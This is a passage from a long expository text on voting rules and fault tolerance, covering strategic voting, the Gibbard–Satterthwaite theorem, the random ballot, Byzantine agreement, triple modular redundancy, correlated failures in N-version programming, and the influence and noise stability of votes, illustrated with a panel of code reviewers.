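Larger majorities can lose in the same way when there are more options. Suppose a share $p$ of the voters rank A first and B second among $m$ options, while the rest rank B first and A last. Each of A's supporters gives A one point more than B, and each of B's supporters gives B $m - 1$ points more than A. B therefore beats A when $(1-p)(m-1) > p$, which simplifies to $p < (m-1)/m$. A majority of just under two-thirds can lose with three options, and a majority of just under 90% can lose with ten.

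If more than half of the voters rank the same option first, plurality, instant-runoff and ranked pairs all elect it. Under plurality, it wins because no other option can have as many first places. Under instant-runoff, it is never eliminated because it can never have the fewest first places. Ranked pairs always elects the Condorcet winner, and this option is the Condorcet winner because the voters who rank it first are already a majority against any other option.

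Someone who wants a compromise may not object to this failure, because in the example with five reviewers, two rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces this disagreement back to Borda and Condorcet, and describes a set of rankings for which there are good arguments for electing either of two candidates. But rankings don't show how much anyone would mind losing. The two reviewers who rank A last might hate it or find all three options nearly equal, and B would win the Borda count by the same margin either way.

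### When lying pays

So far, every reviewer has voted honestly. With two options and majority rule, none of them has a reason not to. A dishonest ballot is a vote for the option the reviewer likes less, so if it changes the result, that option benefits. Voting honestly is therefore safe even for a reviewer who doesn't know how the others will vote. The same is true under weighted voting and two-thirds requirements, because extra support never hurts an option under those rules either.

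This guarantee covers a single vote between two options, but not a series of such votes. Suppose the three reviewers in Condorcet's cycle first vote on A against B, then put the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, reviewer 1's last choice. If reviewer 1 votes for B in the first round instead, B beats A and then C. Reviewer 1 prefers B to C, and so gains by voting dishonestly.

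A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a result they like better by submitting a false ballot. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that accept every possible ranking from every voter and always choose a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, the rule is strategy-proof only if it has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

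Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* lists another way out, a rule under which some option can never win. This helps only if the rule leaves only two possible winners. For example, the reviewers could agree in advance never to reject a change, then vote by majority on whether to merge it now or after revision.

Arrow's theorem helps show why the result holds. Suppose ballots are strict and a strategy-proof rule allows each of three or more options to win. If $x$ wins, and one voter then submits a new ballot that keeps everything previously below $x$ below it, $x$ must still win. Suppose $y$ won instead. If the voter's first ballot ranked $y$ above $x$, a voter who honestly held that ranking could gain by submitting the second ballot, which strategy-proofness rules out. So the first ballot ranks $x$ above $y$, and so does the second. But then a voter who honestly held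 the second ranking could gain by submitting the first, which also contradicts strategy-proofness.

It follows that if everyone ranks $x$ first, $x$ wins. If we take a profile on which $x$ wins and move $x$ to the top of every ballot, one voter at a time, $x$ still wins. It also follows that if $x$ and $y$ take the top two places on every ballot, one of them wins. If another option $z$ won, it would still win after we moved $x$ to the top of each ballot. But everyone would then rank $x$ first, so $x$ would have to win.

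The rule can therefore compare any two options. Move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and see which one wins. These comparisons meet Arrow's conditions, apart from the ban on dictators:

- *Unanimity* holds because an option that everyone ranks first wins.
- *Independence* holds because rearranging the options below the top two never pushes the winner below anything it used to beat.
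- *Transitivity* holds because the same procedure can put three options on top, and the one that wins also beats each of the other two in a separate comparison. Three options therefore can't form a cycle.

Arrow's theorem, which also holds for strict ballots, then implies that one voter is a dictator over these comparisons. The winner under the original rule wins all of its comparisons, so it is always the dictator's favourite.

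In the nine-reviewer example, voters can gain by lying. Under plurality, the two reviewers who want to reject the change get A, their last choice. If both falsely put B first, B wins by five votes to four, which they prefer. The theorem is about one voter lying alone, and a single switch only ties A and B at four votes each. If the tie-breaking rule favours B, the first switch changes the winner, and if it favours A, the second one does. Either way, one of the two reviewers gains by lying, given the ballots that the others have submitted at that point.

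Under the other three rules, no reviewer or group of like-minded reviewers can gain by lying on these nine ballots. A small change to the ballots would make each rule vulnerable to such lying, though the example with five reviewers is enough to show this for the Borda count.

| Rule | Honest ballots | Honest winner | False ballots | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4 × A, B, C; 3 × B, C, A; 2 × C, B, A | A | Both of C's supporters put B first | B |
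| Borda count | 3 × A, B, C; 2 × B, C, A | B | Two of A's supporters submit A, C, B | A |
| Instant-runoff | 4 × A, B, C; 2 × B, C, A; 3 × C, B, A | C | Two of A's supporters put B first | B |
| Ranked pairs | 4 × A, B, C; 3 × B, A, C; 2 × C, B, A | B | All four of A's supporters submit A, C, B | A |

Under ranked pairs, the lie works by creating a cycle. A beats C seven to two, and the false ballots make C beat B six to three. B's honest victory over A, five to four, is the narrowest of the three, so the rule discards it.

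Lies like these can also backfire. If three of A's four supporters tried the Borda trick on the original nine ballots, they would lower B to 18 points but raise C to 19, and C, the option they like least, would win. A voter who lies usually needs to know how the others will vote, and may need some of them to join in. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of 2016, when supporters of John Kasich could have stopped Trump in a plurality election by voting for Marco Rubio, but only if they had known this and coordinated.

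Collecting grades instead of rankings doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved more generally that when each person chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome, only trivial procedures guarantee everyone a best action that doesn't depend on what the others do. Median grading avoids Arrow's theorem, but people can still gain by lying. In the previous section's example, B won with a median of "good", although reviewer 1 liked A better. If reviewer 1 had called B "terrible", its median would have fallen to "poor", and A would have won with "acceptable".

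### How much dishonest voting matters

Some writers argue that supporters of democracy needn't worry about dishonest voting. If everyone avoids wasting a vote on a hopeless third candidate, for instance, the result may be the same as in an honest runoff. Conitzer and Walsh reply that the third candidate may only look hopeless. Most voters might like that candidate, but if each expects the others to vote for someone else, the candidate loses and nobody finds out how popular the candidate was. Voters who know less about the others' intentions also cast less effective ballots.

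Under plurality and the Borda count, a voter who knows the other ballots can easily find a false ballot that gets them a better result, if one exists. They put the option they want to win first, then fill each remaining place with any option that doesn't stop it from winning. Under instant-runoff and ranked pairs, finding such a ballot is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. That difficulty gives a small committee little protection, because with three options a voter has only six rankings without ties to try.

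Restricting the preferences works better when voters' real preferences fit the restriction. The original nine ballots are single-peaked on the line from A to B to C, since nobody ranks the middle option last. If the rule orders the reviewers along that line by their favourites and picks the favourite of the fifth, who is the median, it chooses B. None of them can gain by lying about their favourite, because a supporter of A or C could only move the median further from the option they prefer. A committee could reject any ballot that isn't single-peaked, but as Conitzer and Walsh point out, that just forces some voters to lie.

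Dasgupta and Maskin show that when voters' rankings are restricted to some set, only majority rule, by which they mean electing the Condorcet winner, can meet six conditions. The rule must treat voters equally, treat options equally, respect unanimous preferences, nearly always give a clear winner, keep the same winner when losing options leave the ballot, and be impossible to manipulate, even by small groups. Majority rule meets all six whenever the set of rankings can't produce a Condorcet cycle. This extends May's theorem beyond two options. The proof assumes an infinitely large electorate, in which exact ties have zero probability, so it is a better guide to national elections than to a panel of nine. They also say that evidence from places such as Australia and Ireland, where voters have long ranked candidates, suggests that a Condorcet winner nearly always exists.

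### Drawing one ballot by lot

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover rules that use chance, such as the random ballot, in which the group draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Even with three or more options, voters cannot gain by voting dishonestly under this rule. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then listing their true favourite first gets the voter that option.

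Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out what else voting rules can achieve by using chance. In his model, voters rank the options without ties, and a rule assigns each option a probability of winning. A voter gains by lying if the lie raises their expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes to that voter, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is strategy-proof only if no voter can gain by lying, whatever values they place on the options, as long as those values fit their ranking.

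He proved that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over two types of simpler rule. In a *unilateral* rule, only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome. In a *duple* rule, only two fixed options can win. The random ballot is a lottery over unilateral rules. A lottery over duple rules could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Voters can't gain by lying under this rule either, but it can choose an option that every voter ranks below another, because the better option may not be drawn. With three or more options, the only strategy-proof rules that never choose such an option are lotteries over dictators. If the rule must also treat voters equally, each voter has the same chance of being the dictator, and the rule is the random ballot.

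The random ballot's drawback is that it uses only first choices. On the nine ballots, A wins with probability 4/9, B with 3/9 and C with 2/9, so A is the most likely winner even though it would lose to either B or C in a head-to-head vote. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's theorem implies that no strategy-proof rule always elects the Condorcet winner, even if the rule uses chance.

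A compromise can do even worse under the random ballot. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, to rewrite the code from scratch. A, C and D are each the favourite of three reviewers, and all nine put B second. B beats each of the others by six to three, but the random ballot never chooses it. If each reviewer values their favourite at 1, B at 0.9 and the other two options at 0, the random ballot is worth 1/3 to each of them, so all nine would rather have B for certain. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, any strategy-proof rule that never gives the voters a lottery when they would all prefer another must be an ordinary dictatorship.

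Gibbard called the random ballot unattractive and regarded lotteries over unilateral and duple rules as grossly defective ways for a community to decide. Conitzer and Walsh are milder, saying that some of them are perhaps not entirely unreasonable. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of the random ballot to ballots with ties can combine its efficiency with even a much weaker form of its protection against lying.

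The random ballot limits the power of any one voter. With $n$ voters, a faulty or hostile one decides the outcome with probability $1/n$, whereas a faulty dictator decides it every time. But that probability doesn't shrink when the other voters agree. If eight of nine reviewers vote to reject a dangerous change and the ninth approves everything, the change always fails under majority vote but passes one time in nine under the random ballot. Over 20 such decisions, the ninth reviewer has about a 90% chance of getting at least one dangerous change through.

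## How many faulty voters a majority can absorb

A majority vote avoids the random ballot's weakness, because even four faulty reviewers out of nine, acting together, can't get a dangerous change through if the other five reject it.

Suppose $f$ of the $n$ voters are faulty and the rest all give the same answer. The faulty voters may answer at random, get stuck on one answer, or work together to do as much damage as possible. The working voters still have a majority if $n - f > f$, so the smallest group that can absorb $f$ faults has $n = 2f + 1$ members. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin give the same total, as $f$ faulty components plus $f + 1$ good ones.

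No fixed rule can tolerate $f$ faulty voters with fewer than $2f+1$ voters in total. Suppose there are only $2f$ voters, and half approve a change while half reject it. If the faulty voters are those who approve, the right decision is to reject the change, and if they are those who reject, the right decision is to approve it. The ballots are the same in both cases, so any rule that gets one right gets the other wrong.

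Milder faults require fewer voters. If faulty voters fail only by not voting, $f + 1$ voters are enough to tolerate $f$ faults, since every ballot that arrives is correct. When there are many possible answers, plurality voting can pick the right one even if most voters are faulty, provided the faulty voters don't agree with each other. If six of nine voters name six different wrong numbers, the three who name the right one win.

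A group may also need only to detect a fault rather than outvote it. If $f + 1$ voters all agree, at least one of them is working, so the answer is right. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems that relied on this. On the Airbus A310, two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red when the programs disagreed. This approach works only if the system can do something safe while the disagreement is unresolved.

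If reviewer 1 is the dictator, the other eight can fail without affecting any decision, but a fault in reviewer 1 can spoil any decision. If four of the nine reviewers fail at random, there is a 4/9 chance that the dictator is among them, while a majority vote is safe. If five fail at random and act together, they are certain to control a majority vote but have only a 5/9 chance of controlling a dictatorship. An attacker who can choose whom to target needs to take over one reviewer in a dictatorship, compared with five under majority vote. However, a group with a dictator can devote all its resources to protecting one person.

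### Close votes

When the working voters don't all agree, the number of faulty votes a majority can absorb depends on the size of its lead. Each vote that switches from the winning side to the losing side cuts the lead by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. A lead of $m$ votes therefore survives $k$ such switches only if $2k < m$. If $2k = m$, the result is a tie.

If nine voters split 5–4, a single changed vote reverses the result. If they split 7–2, reversing the result takes three changed votes, because two would still leave a 5–4 majority.

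| Honest count | Lead | Changed votes it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 9 | 4 |
| 8–1 | 7 | 3 |
| 7–2 | 5 | 2 |
| 6–3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5–4 | 1 | 0 |

Each honest dissenter reduces by one the number of reversed ballots a majority can absorb. A missing ballot cuts the lead by only half as much as a reversed one, so a 7–2 majority still wins, 3–2, if four of its seven ballots are lost.

The rule also works in reverse, for someone who sees only the final count. If the count is 7–2 and at most two ballots are suspect, the same side would have won without the faults. If it is 5–4, even one suspect ballot leaves the result in doubt. (This is about the worst case. Errors that strike every vote at random partly cancel out.)

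Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a few traitors can sway a majority only if the loyal voters are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable when the voters are combining preferences, but less convincing when they are judging a fact. If the reviewers split 5–4 on whether a change will crash the program, one answer is still wrong, and a single faulty ballot can make it win.

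Raising the approval threshold makes it harder for faulty reviewers to force a change through but easier for them to block one. If a change needs six approvals out of nine, it takes six faulty reviewers to force through a change that everyone else rejects, but only four to block a change that everyone else wants. Under majority rule, either would take five.

### Three units and a vote

Engineers use the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In *triple modular redundancy*, three identical units do the same calculation, and a voting circuit passes on the answer that at least two of them give. The idea goes back to von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how much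 more reliable it could make computers that nobody can repair while they are running.

Let $p$ be the probability that a unit works throughout its task, and suppose that the units fail independently and that the voting circuit is perfect. The system works if all three units do, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two do, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. Its reliability is therefore

$$R = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

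For $p = 0.9$, this gives $2.43 - 1.458 = 0.972$, so the risk of failure falls from 10% to 2.8%. The gain over a single unit is $R - p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.5. Below that, it is more likely than not that at least two units fail and spoil the vote, so a single unit is more reliable.

The same computer can fall on either side of that line, depending on how long it has to run. Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed that a unit's reliability decays exponentially with time. After its average time to failure, a single unit has a 37% chance of still working, while three units with a vote have only about a 31% chance by the formula. They proposed voting more often, on smaller parts. If the computer consists of 60 equal modules, each in triplicate with its own vote, its reliability rises to 95%, as long as the voting circuits never fail.

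Of course, voting circuits do fail. If the vote counter works with probability $c$, and a broken counter always gives the wrong result, the reliability of the whole arrangement is $c(3p^2 - 2p^3)$. This is better than a single unit only if

$$c > \frac{1}{3p - 2p^2}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, the counter's reliability must exceed $1/1.08$, or about 0.926.

| Reliability of one unit | Three units, perfect counter | Counter must exceed |
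|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | No counter is good enough |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.926 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.9903 |

The system can't be more reliable than the counter, so the counter has to be more reliable than the units whose votes it counts. Von Neumann made this point about any network that ends in a single component. Comparing three answers is usually much simpler than producing one, which makes this requirement easier to meet. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered 0.999 a reasonable reliability for one module's voting circuitry over one or two hundred hours.

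They also used three voting circuits at each stage instead of one, so that a single broken circuit wouldn't necessarily make the computer fail. With circuits of that quality, 67 modules were enough for a reliability of 95%. Reliability peaked at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules, beyond which the additional voting circuits lowered it. The computer with about 1,000 modules would be about six times the size of the original, and half of it would be voting circuitry. The 67-module version would be 3.2 times the size of the original.

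Von Neumann looked at what happens in a long chain of votes, where each stage takes its inputs from the one before. Suppose each input is wrong with probability $\eta$, and each counter reverses the correct majority with probability $\varepsilon$. The output is then wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If the counter's failure rate $\varepsilon$ is 1/6 or more, repeated voting pushes the error towards one half, however accurate the original inputs were, and the output eventually carries no information. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6, the error settles at roughly $\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$. For example, a counter that fails 8% of the time leaves a final error of about 10%.

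To get below the error rate of a single counter, von Neumann replaced the single output with a bundle of many lines, all carrying the same message. He read the bundle as "yes" if nearly all the lines were on and as "no" if nearly all were off. A few broken components then disturb only a few lines. This takes a great deal of equipment, and whoever reads the bundle must still be able to tell "nearly all" from "nearly none".

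### When the voters count for themselves

A group may have no one whom every member trusts to count the votes. Suppose five reviewers send their ballots directly to each other, and each counts the votes separately. Reviewers 1 and 2 approve a change, 3 and 4 reject it, and reviewer 5 is faulty. She tells the first two that she approves and the other two that she rejects. Reviewers 1 and 2 count three approvals and merge the change, while reviewers 3 and 4 count three rejections and discard it.

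A *Byzantine fault* is one in which a voter may do anything, including sending different messages to different voters. If the working voters all agree, such a fault does no extra harm, since each of them still sees a majority for the right answer. But if they disagree, they may end up with two different decisions. To avoid this, all working voters must count the same list of ballots, so the group needs a reliable way to pass on each ballot.

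Lamport and colleagues describe this as a problem about generals who besiege a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Voters can solve their own version of the problem by taking turns as commander, each sending their ballot as the order.

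Three generals can't do this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander.

Now suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order that he received, so he retreats. Both lieutenants are loyal, and they have done different things. (Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field, and refer readers to a rigorous proof.)

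Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes it on to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and at most one false one, so he follows the real order. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders, but the three loyal lieutenants exchange them honestly, so they all apply the same procedure to the same orders and reach the same answer.

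Coping with $f$ traitors takes at least $3f + 1$ generals. Suppose a method worked for six generals with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the part of two of the six. If one of the three were a traitor, that traitor would play only two of the six parts, which the method could handle. But no method works for three generals with one traitor, so none works for six with two. The same argument applies to any group of $3f$ or fewer.

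The method for four generals extends to larger groups by adding rounds of reports about reports, but the number of messages grows quickly. With four members, passing on one ballot takes nine messages, so sharing all four ballots takes 36. With seven members, two of them traitors, one ballot takes 156 messages and the whole vote takes 1,092.

Unforgeable signatures reduce the number of members needed. If a treacherous commander signs both an order to attack and an order to retreat, the two lieutenants can compare the orders, see that he is a traitor, and follow a rule fixed in advance, such as "retreat if the orders conflict". With signatures, loyal generals can agree on a single list of ballots however many traitors there are. The majority on that list still gives the right answer only if the working voters outnumber the faulty ones, so the requirement returns to $2f + 1$ members.

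| Who counts | Members needed for 1, 2 or 3 faults | What the group relies on |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted counter | 3, 5, 7 | The counter works |
| Each member, with signed messages | 3, 5, 7 | Nobody can forge a working member's signature |
| Each member, with unsigned messages | 4, 7, 10 | Members know who sent each message |

A trusted counter is by far the least demanding arrangement, because each voter sends one ballot to one place and can't show different ballots to different people. But it adds another single point of failure. All three arrangements assume that messages from working members arrive and that everyone can tell when a message is missing.

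Course slides from the University of Washington explain the number $3f + 1$ in another way, using a group of servers that hold copies of the same data. Up to $f$ servers may never reply to a user's request, so the user waits for $2f + 1$ matching replies out of $3f + 1$. Any two sets of that size share at least $f + 1$ servers, of which at most $f$ are faulty. At least one working server is therefore in both sets, which prevents a user from accepting out-of-date information after an update.

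A dictator still has to communicate the decision to the other members, and a faulty dictator can tell half of them to attack and the other half to retreat.

### Why the median resists faults

Sometimes the group has to choose a number. Suppose five reviewers estimate how many days a release needs for testing, and answer 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12. The mean is 10.4 and the median is 10. If the fifth reviewer's account is faulty and submits 1,000 instead of 12, the mean rises to 208, while the median is still 10.

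If there is no limit on the answers, one faulty voter among $n$ can move the mean to any number, because raising their own answer by $nd$ raises the mean by $d$. A fixed scale limits the damage. For example, if nine reviewers each score a change on a scale from 0 to 10, no single reviewer can move the average by more than 10/9.

The median has a guarantee much like the one for majority vote. If at most $f$ of $2f + 1$ voters are faulty, the median always lies within the range of the working voters' answers, whatever the faulty ones submit. It is the answer in position $f + 1$ when the answers are in order, so at least $f + 1$ answers are no higher than the median. At most $f$ of these come from faulty voters, so at least one comes from a working voter. By the same argument, at least one working voter gave an answer no lower than the median. When more than half of the voters give the same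 answer, the median is that answer, and Lamport and colleagues use the median as one way of taking a majority.

However, the guarantee doesn't help much if the working voters' answers are far apart. If two of them answer 10 and two answer 30, a faulty fifth voter can put the median anywhere from 10 to 30, just as a single voter can decide a close vote.

An Airbus A330 flying near Western Australia in October 2008 had three sources for a critical measurement, the angle at which the air met the wings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset*, the plane's computers compared all three values but normally used the average of the first two in their calculations, rather than the median of all three. If either of the first two differed sharply from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well except when one source produced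 several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. On that flight, spikes from one unit got past this check, and many people were injured.

With two sources working, the median of all three would have stayed between the two working sources' values throughout. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes a different remedy, the manufacturer's interim fix, which kept the average of two values but dropped the 1.2-second delay and added other consistency checks.

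### Single points of failure inside a vote

The limit of $2f + 1$ assumes that each ballot has equal weight and that a single fault affects only one ballot. Either assumption can fail without any visible change in the vote.

Suppose three voters have weights 5, 2 and 2. A majority of the nine votes is five, which the first voter has alone, so the rule is a dictatorship. With weights 4, 3 and 2, no voter has a majority alone, but any two together do. This is the same rule as one vote each, and it can absorb one faulty voter. The weights are a poor guide to who has power, since the first voter has only one vote fewer in the second case.

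When all the working voters agree, a weighted vote can absorb $f$ faults as long as the $f$ largest weights add up to less than half of the total. If two of nine reviewers have three votes each and the others have one, the total is 13. The vote absorbs two faults but not three, because the three largest weights add up to seven. With equal weights it would absorb four. A committee that keeps giving more weight to whoever has been right most often could unintentionally create a dictator.

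Several copies of one voter have the same effect as unequal weights. If three of five reviewers are copies of the same program, a bug that makes them approve a dangerous change gives it a majority. For such faults, the panel is equivalent to one voter with weight 3 and two with weight 1. Four copies among nine voters are less dangerous because the other five can outvote them, but only if all five agree. One person with several accounts has the same effect as copies of a program, as do reviewers who always copy a colleague.

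The voters may also share an input. If five careful reviewers all rely on one test report, and somebody has altered it, all five may vote to merge a faulty change. More reviewers wouldn't help unless some of them ran the tests again. Lamport and colleagues found that in computer systems, a faulty sensor can also give different values to different processors, so that even working processors disagree. Connecting all the processors to the same wire doesn't solve this, because some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1. Even a working clock can give two processors different times if they read it just as it changes. The generals' method makes the processors use the same value, but the system also needs several sensors to make that value correct.

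### Programs that failed together

Copies of a program share all of its bugs, so an obvious remedy is to have different people write programs for the same task and take a majority vote on the programs' outputs. Engineers call this *N-version programming*. It should work well if independently written programs also fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each version so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them.

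Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already run several million tests. Each test required 241 yes-or-no answers, and a program failed the test if it crashed or got any answer wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times in a million. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened only about 126 times. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

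| Versions failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

These figures also make it possible to work out how much a vote would have helped. An average version failed about 700 tests. For a trio chosen at random from the 27, independence would mean that two or more members failed together on about one test in the million. The actual average over all trios is about 37. A vote of three would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of about 19, which is a large improvement, but independence would have promised more than 600. (Versions that fail the same test may get different results wrong, so a vote on each of the 241 results would sometimes have done better than this.)

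The students' backgrounds don't seem to explain the shared failures. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one program tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and overlooked the case of 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

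Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Either way, programmers who are kept apart can still find the same things difficult, even though they can't copy each other's errors.

The experiment covered one task, and the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works. They thought that using more versions might make up the difference. Some supporters of the method objected to the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

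It would be even harder to show that the programs in a particular set fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must hardly ever fail. If an aircraft's software may fail only once in a billion hours, testing it for that long on a single computer would take more than 100,000 years. Independence is a more plausible assumption for hardware that wears out, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, but design faults are present from the start in every unit that shares the design.

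Cost used to be another obstacle, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people are experimenting with many versions written to the same specification. This makes larger votes affordable. But if all the versions come from one model, they may share more faults than programs written separately by 27 students.

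## Random errors and the influence of a single vote

Fewer faulty ballots can overturn a majority when its lead is small, so how often an ordinary error changes the result depends on how often votes are close. The usual starting assumption for calculating this is that votes are *evenly random*, meaning that each voter approves or rejects with equal probability, independently of the others.

The *influence* of a voter is the probability that changing that voter's ballot changes the outcome. O'Donnell (2014), in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions*, credits the idea to the geneticist Penrose and says that the lawyer Banzhaf later popularised it. A dictator has influence 1 and everyone else has influence 0. Under majority rule, a ballot matters only when the other voters are tied. With three voters, the other two split half of the time, so each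 voter's influence is 0.5. With nine, the other eight split 4–4 in 70 of their 256 combinations of votes, which gives 0.273. For a large number of voters $n$, the influence is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If each voter chooses between two candidates by an independent fair coin flip, the chance that a single vote decides a majority election is about 8% with 101 voters and around one in ten thousand with a hundred million. In *Designing Stable Elections*, Heilman (2020) suggests that the second figure may be a compelling reason to vote.

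Influence also measures how much a voter's power differs from their weight. If reviewer 1 has three votes and four colleagues have one each, her influence is 0.875, because she decides unless all four agree, while each colleague's is 0.125. She has three times as many votes as each colleague but seven times the influence. In the United Nations Security Council, a resolution needs all five permanent members and at least four of the other ten. Of the 16,384 ways the other 14 members can vote, Heilman counted 848 in which a permanent member's vote is decisive and 84 in which a non-permanent member's vote is.

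Influence measures a voter's power to change the result after seeing everyone else's ballot. Suppose a rule follows the majority of the other voters if reviewer 1 approves, and does the opposite if she rejects. Her influence is 1, since changing her ballot always changes the result. But if she has to vote without knowing the others' ballots, her vote doesn't change the probability that the group approves. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, uses this example to separate a voter's power when she knows the other ballots from her power when she doesn't.

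### One random slip

If nine people vote at random, with either choice equally likely, and one randomly chosen ballot is then reversed, a dictatorship's decision changes only when that ballot is the dictator's, which happens one time in nine, or 11%. A majority decision is more vulnerable, changing 27% of the time, because 49% of the votes end 5–4, and reversing any of the five winning ballots then changes the result.

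The sum of all voters' influences is 1 for a dictatorship and about 2.46 for a majority of nine. Mossel shows that a dictatorship has the smallest possible sum among balanced rules, which approve on exactly half of the profiles. Majority rule has the largest sum among rules under which extra support never hurts an option.

This high total has a benefit as well as a drawback. Under such rules, a voter with influence $I$ is on the winning side with probability $(1+I)/2$. On average, 5.7 of the nine reviewers therefore agree with a majority decision, compared with five under a dictator. No rule can do better than majority rule on this measure, because its result always matches the opinion of the larger group. But a rule that responds to more people's opinions also lets more people's errors affect the result.

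### When every ballot may be wrong

Suppose each recorded ballot is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. In *Three Puzzles on Mathematics, Computation, and Games*, Kalai (2018) recalls studying this with Itai Benjamini and Oded Schramm, using an error rate of 1%. They published the work a year before the disputed Florida recount of 2000.

A dictator's decision changes with probability $e$. For majority rule, the probability approaches

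$$\frac{\arccos(1-2e)}{\pi}$$

as the number of voters grows. With $e = 0.01$, that is 1% for the dictator and about 6.4% for a very large electorate. Smaller groups fall in between, at 1.5% for three voters, 2.4% for nine and 5.4% for 101.

The proof that no balanced rule beats a dictator uses the rule's *noise stability*. With votes and results coded as 1 and −1, the noise stability $s$ is the average product of the result from the intended ballots and the result from the recorded ones. This product is 1 if the results agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability of a changed result is $(1-s)/2$.

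Any yes-or-no rule is a sum of products of votes, each with a coefficient, and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The majority of three voters, for instance, is

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3}{2}.$$

Single votes carry three-quarters of the total weight, and the product of all three votes carries the other quarter. An error rate of $e$ multiplies the contribution of a single vote by $1-2e$ and that of the product by $(1-2e)^3$, because an error in any one of the three votes reverses the product. At an error rate of 1%, the stability is $0.75 \times 0.98 + 0.25 \times 0.98^3 = 0.970$, which gives the 1.5% above.

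A balanced rule has no constant term, so its stability is highest, at 0.98, when all its weight is on single votes. A weighted sum of single votes can always equal 1 or −1 only if it has one term, so the most stable balanced rule must either copy one voter or always reverse that voter's vote. O'Donnell calls this conclusion "somewhat disappointing from the standpoint of election fairness".

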